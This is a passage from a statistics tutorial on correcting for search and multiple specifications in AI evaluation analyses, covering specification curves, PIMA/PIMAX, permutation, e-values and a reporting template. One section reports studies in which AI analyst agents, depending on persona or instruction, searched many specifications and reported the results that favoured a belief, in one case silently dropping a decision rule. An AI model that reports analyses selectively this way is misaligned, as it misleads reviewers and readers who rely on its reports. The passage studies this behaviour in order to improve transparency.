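The specifications mostly reuse the same answers, so a chance pattern in one will appear in the others, and 18 significant results out of 18 should not be counted as 18 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a slice is unrelated to failure but has a z of 3.3 by chance in one specification, and that its z statistics in any two specifications have a correlation of 0.9. In a second specification, its z would average 3.0 and would be significant at the uncorrected 5% level about 99% of the time.

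The share of significant specifications also depends on which ones the analyst includes. Adding ten variants of a favourable scoring rule would raise the share without adding any evidence. Gringras states that the counts of significant specifications are not a separate test. The evidence that the map-reduce effect is not due to chance comes from the main test, whose corrected p-value is below 10<sup>−56</sup>. The curve also shows that the effect does not depend on the three choices that were varied.

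A multiverse does not correct for the search either. If the analyst fixes one main specification in advance, correcting for 2,036 candidates is enough for a claim about that specification. If the analyst runs all four specifications and reports the strongest gap in any of them, the correction must cover 8,144 candidates. Under Bonferroni, this raises the gap needed for a 100-task slice from 23.9 points to about 25.6.

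### The objection to medians

By default, a specification curve analysis tests the median effect across specifications. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. It can also have more power if the specifications are interchangeable ways of measuring the same thing. Rognon-Vael and Rossell object that the median can mislead when the true effects differ. They cite a 2019 study of British teenagers that used a specification curve and concluded that the link between technology use and well-being was too small to matter. The link was close to zero for television but substantial for internet and social media use, and the median did not show this difference.

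The median also hides large, opposite changes in Gringras's sycophancy results. Under map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. The median change across the five models tested was a rise of 1.2 points.

Rognon-Vael and Rossell also object to taking a median over different sets of control variables. In the earlier example, the gap on legal tasks was 12 points overall and zero among tasks of equal length. The median of the two is 6 points, which is not an estimate of either gap. They recommend reporting each effect separately and correcting for the number of tests.

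### Testing across specifications with PIMA and PIMAX

Post-selection inference in multiverse analysis (PIMA), which Girardi and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests all the specifications together. It uses the sign-flipping tests described in the section on permutation, with the same random flips in every specification. This preserves the correlations between specifications, so near-identical ones add little to the correction. Each set of flips gives one combined statistic, such as the mean or maximum across specifications, and the analyst compares the observed combined statistic with the values from the random flips.

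Vesely and Andreella (2026), in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, describe three questions that this approach can answer:

- Is there an effect in at least one specification? A single global p-value answers this.
- How many specifications have an effect? The method gives a lower bound on the number, at a chosen confidence level.
- Which ones have an effect? Each specification gets an adjusted p-value with familywise control, so the analyst can look at all the results and then choose which to report.

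They note that specification curve analysis answers only the first question, and that its theory, which covers linear models, does not extend easily to others, such as the logistic regressions that suit pass/fail outcomes.

PIMA assumes independent observations. Vesely and Andreella's PIMAX extends it to clustered observations, such as several tasks about one document. It fits a separate regression within each cluster, summarizes the cluster as one number and flips signs for whole clusters. They simulated yes/no outcomes in 20 to 40 clusters of 10 or 20 observations, with 100 specifications. The usual alternative, mixed models with a Holm correction, produced too many false positives, especially with few clusters. PIMAX kept the error rate at or below 5%, allowing for simulation error. In every design, combining specifications by their mean gave more power than using their maximum.

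For the invented evaluation, PIMAX would be a poor fit if each document had only four tasks. A regression on four pass/fail outcomes is unstable, and adding documents does not reduce the bias in the summaries. The method also assumes that each specification correctly describes the average of those summaries. A valid test across specifications does not ensure that each one is sensible. In a 48-specification analysis of a survey of older Italians, for example, some models associated more chronic illness with less disability.

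Permutation can correct for searching over both candidates and specifications. The analyst shuffles outcomes across tasks, keeping each task's full set together, including how each scoring rule marked the answer and whether the script could read it. After each shuffle, the analyst repeats the search under all four specifications and records the strongest z across all slices and specifications. Comparing the observed winner with these maxima gives a p-value that accounts for all 8,144 combinations of slice and specification and their overlap.

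### Combining specifications with e-values

Because an e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis, Markov's inequality limits its chance of reaching 20 to 1/20. Rejecting at 20 therefore gives a 5% test. One way to get an e-value is to convert a p-value:

$$e = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}} - 1.$$

The average of several e-values is an e-value, even if they depend on one another. Suppose the analyst had named the winning pair in advance. Its p-values in the four specifications, in the order of the table, are 0.00097, 0.0039, 0.18 and 0.50, which convert to e-values of about 31, 15, 1.3 and 0.4. The first e-value alone exceeds the threshold of 20, but the average is 12, so the analyst could not reject the hypothesis that the pair is unrelated to failure in all four specifications.

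In Rognon-Vael and Rossell's simulations, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure had slightly more power than e-values with 25 hypotheses and 1,000 observations, and slightly less with 100 hypotheses and 10,000 observations. Of the 40 pairs of technology and outcome in the teenager data, 12 were significant without correction, seven with Benjamini–Yekutieli and four with e-values. In the invented search, Benjamini–Yekutieli effectively multiplies the winning pair's p-value by 8.2, and converting it to an e-value multiplies it by 33.

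E-values are more useful for adding evidence over time. If two datasets are independent, the product of their e-values is also an e-value, even if the analyst decided to collect the second after seeing the first. In the British data, the e-value for television and depression was 0.8, which is no evidence of a link. In a separate survey it was about 127,000. The product, about 101,000, is strong evidence of a link in at least one of the two populations. An analyst could likewise multiply the e-values from an evaluation and from fresh tasks, but only for a candidate named before the first evaluation. If the analyst picks a candidate because its e-value was the largest, that value no longer meets the definition of an e-value.

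### What AI analysts show about unlogged searches

Language models can now run the entire analysis, which makes it easy to try many specifications and report only one. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI analysts three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. They varied the underlying model and the persona in the prompt, from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that encouraged a search for supporting results. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed an audit by another AI system, which read the full transcripts. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the sceptical and encouraging personas by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

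The audit reduced the persona's effect but did not remove it. It rejected 57% of runs with the most aggressive persona and 23% of those with a neutral one. Bertran and colleagues conclude that AI-generated analyses should come with multiverse-style reporting and the exact prompts.

Reviewers who see only the final report have much less information. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four scientific questions and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 specifications in ten rounds and reported one. On a question about immigration and support for the welfare state, the agents' reported effects differed in the direction of their beliefs. The difference shrank but persisted after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

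An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 final reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The logs, but not the reports, showed how the opposing groups reached different results. Their results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the groups chose what to try next. The gap widened further when they picked a result that suited their belief.

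The studies disagree about whether a belief alone is enough. Bertran and colleagues found that personas with different expectations, but no instruction to seek support, differed only modestly. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question and found that giving an agent a prior belief shifted neither its average estimates nor its verdicts. The findings may differ because Miao and colleagues required each agent to reduce 100 specifications to one, which gave its belief more opportunity to affect the result. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results, however, raised the share of Claude Code's runs that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. The agent had dropped its rule for turning estimates into a verdict, so a log of estimates would not reveal this change unless it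 also included the prompt and the decision rule.

Miao and colleagues use such logs to place a reported result among the alternatives. To calculate its m-value, they find the share of defensible specifications with a result at least as high as the reported one and the share with a result at least as low, then double the smaller share. For the immigration question, agents logged over 6,000 specifications for about $100, and 4,392 remained after quality control and methodological review. Of the analyses human teams had reported on the question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. An m-value measures how unusual a result is among the analyses that agents happened to generate. It is not the probability of a false finding, and a result that is typical of all the specifications can still be due to chance.

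An analyst should keep the log by saving the code and every output that used the outcomes, which is safer than writing it from memory or filling in a form afterwards. Balaji and colleagues reconstruct the choices in a collection of analyses from the code, and some of those choices never appear in the written reports. They add that fixed lists of choices miss some of what analysts do, citing Bertran and colleagues' finding that about a third of 1,120 recovered items fell outside a predefined list.

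### A reporting template

The following items would let a reader check the claim, with entries from the invented evaluation as examples.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate list | Every feature, cutoff and combination that the search could have reported, and how the analyst labelled the tasks | 12 features, 2,036 slices |
| Search log | Code and output for every step that used the outcomes, including plots, abandoned features and repeated runs | Includes a column the analyst deleted after seeing no gap |
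| Prompts | The exact prompts and versions for the tested model, any judge and any AI analyst | The output limit, which cut off some of the answers |
| Correction | The error rate, the method, the family and the rule for declaring a finding | Familywise, 5%, maximum test with 9,999 shuffles |
| Every specification | The result under each one, which one was the main one, options the analyst rejected and why, and disagreement between unchanged reruns | Four specifications, with gaps from 3.9 to 18.7 points |
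| Null results | Candidates that failed, with intervals, and the smallest gap the search could reliably detect | No slice passed |

The last item matters because a search that finds nothing may simply have been too small. With 400 tasks and a Bonferroni correction for 2,036 candidates, a slice of 100 tasks needs a true gap of about 29 points for an 80% chance of detection. A summary of the invented search could read:

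> The search covered 2,036 slices of 400 tasks, built from 12 features. The strongest gap was 18.7 points, for multi-step tasks with a table. Its familywise-adjusted p-value was 0.59, so the search identified no explanation at the 5% level. Across four specifications, the gap for this slice ranged from 3.9 to 18.7 points. The gap fell most when the analysis left out 24 answers that the script could not read. The search could easily have missed real gaps smaller than about 29 points in a slice of this size.
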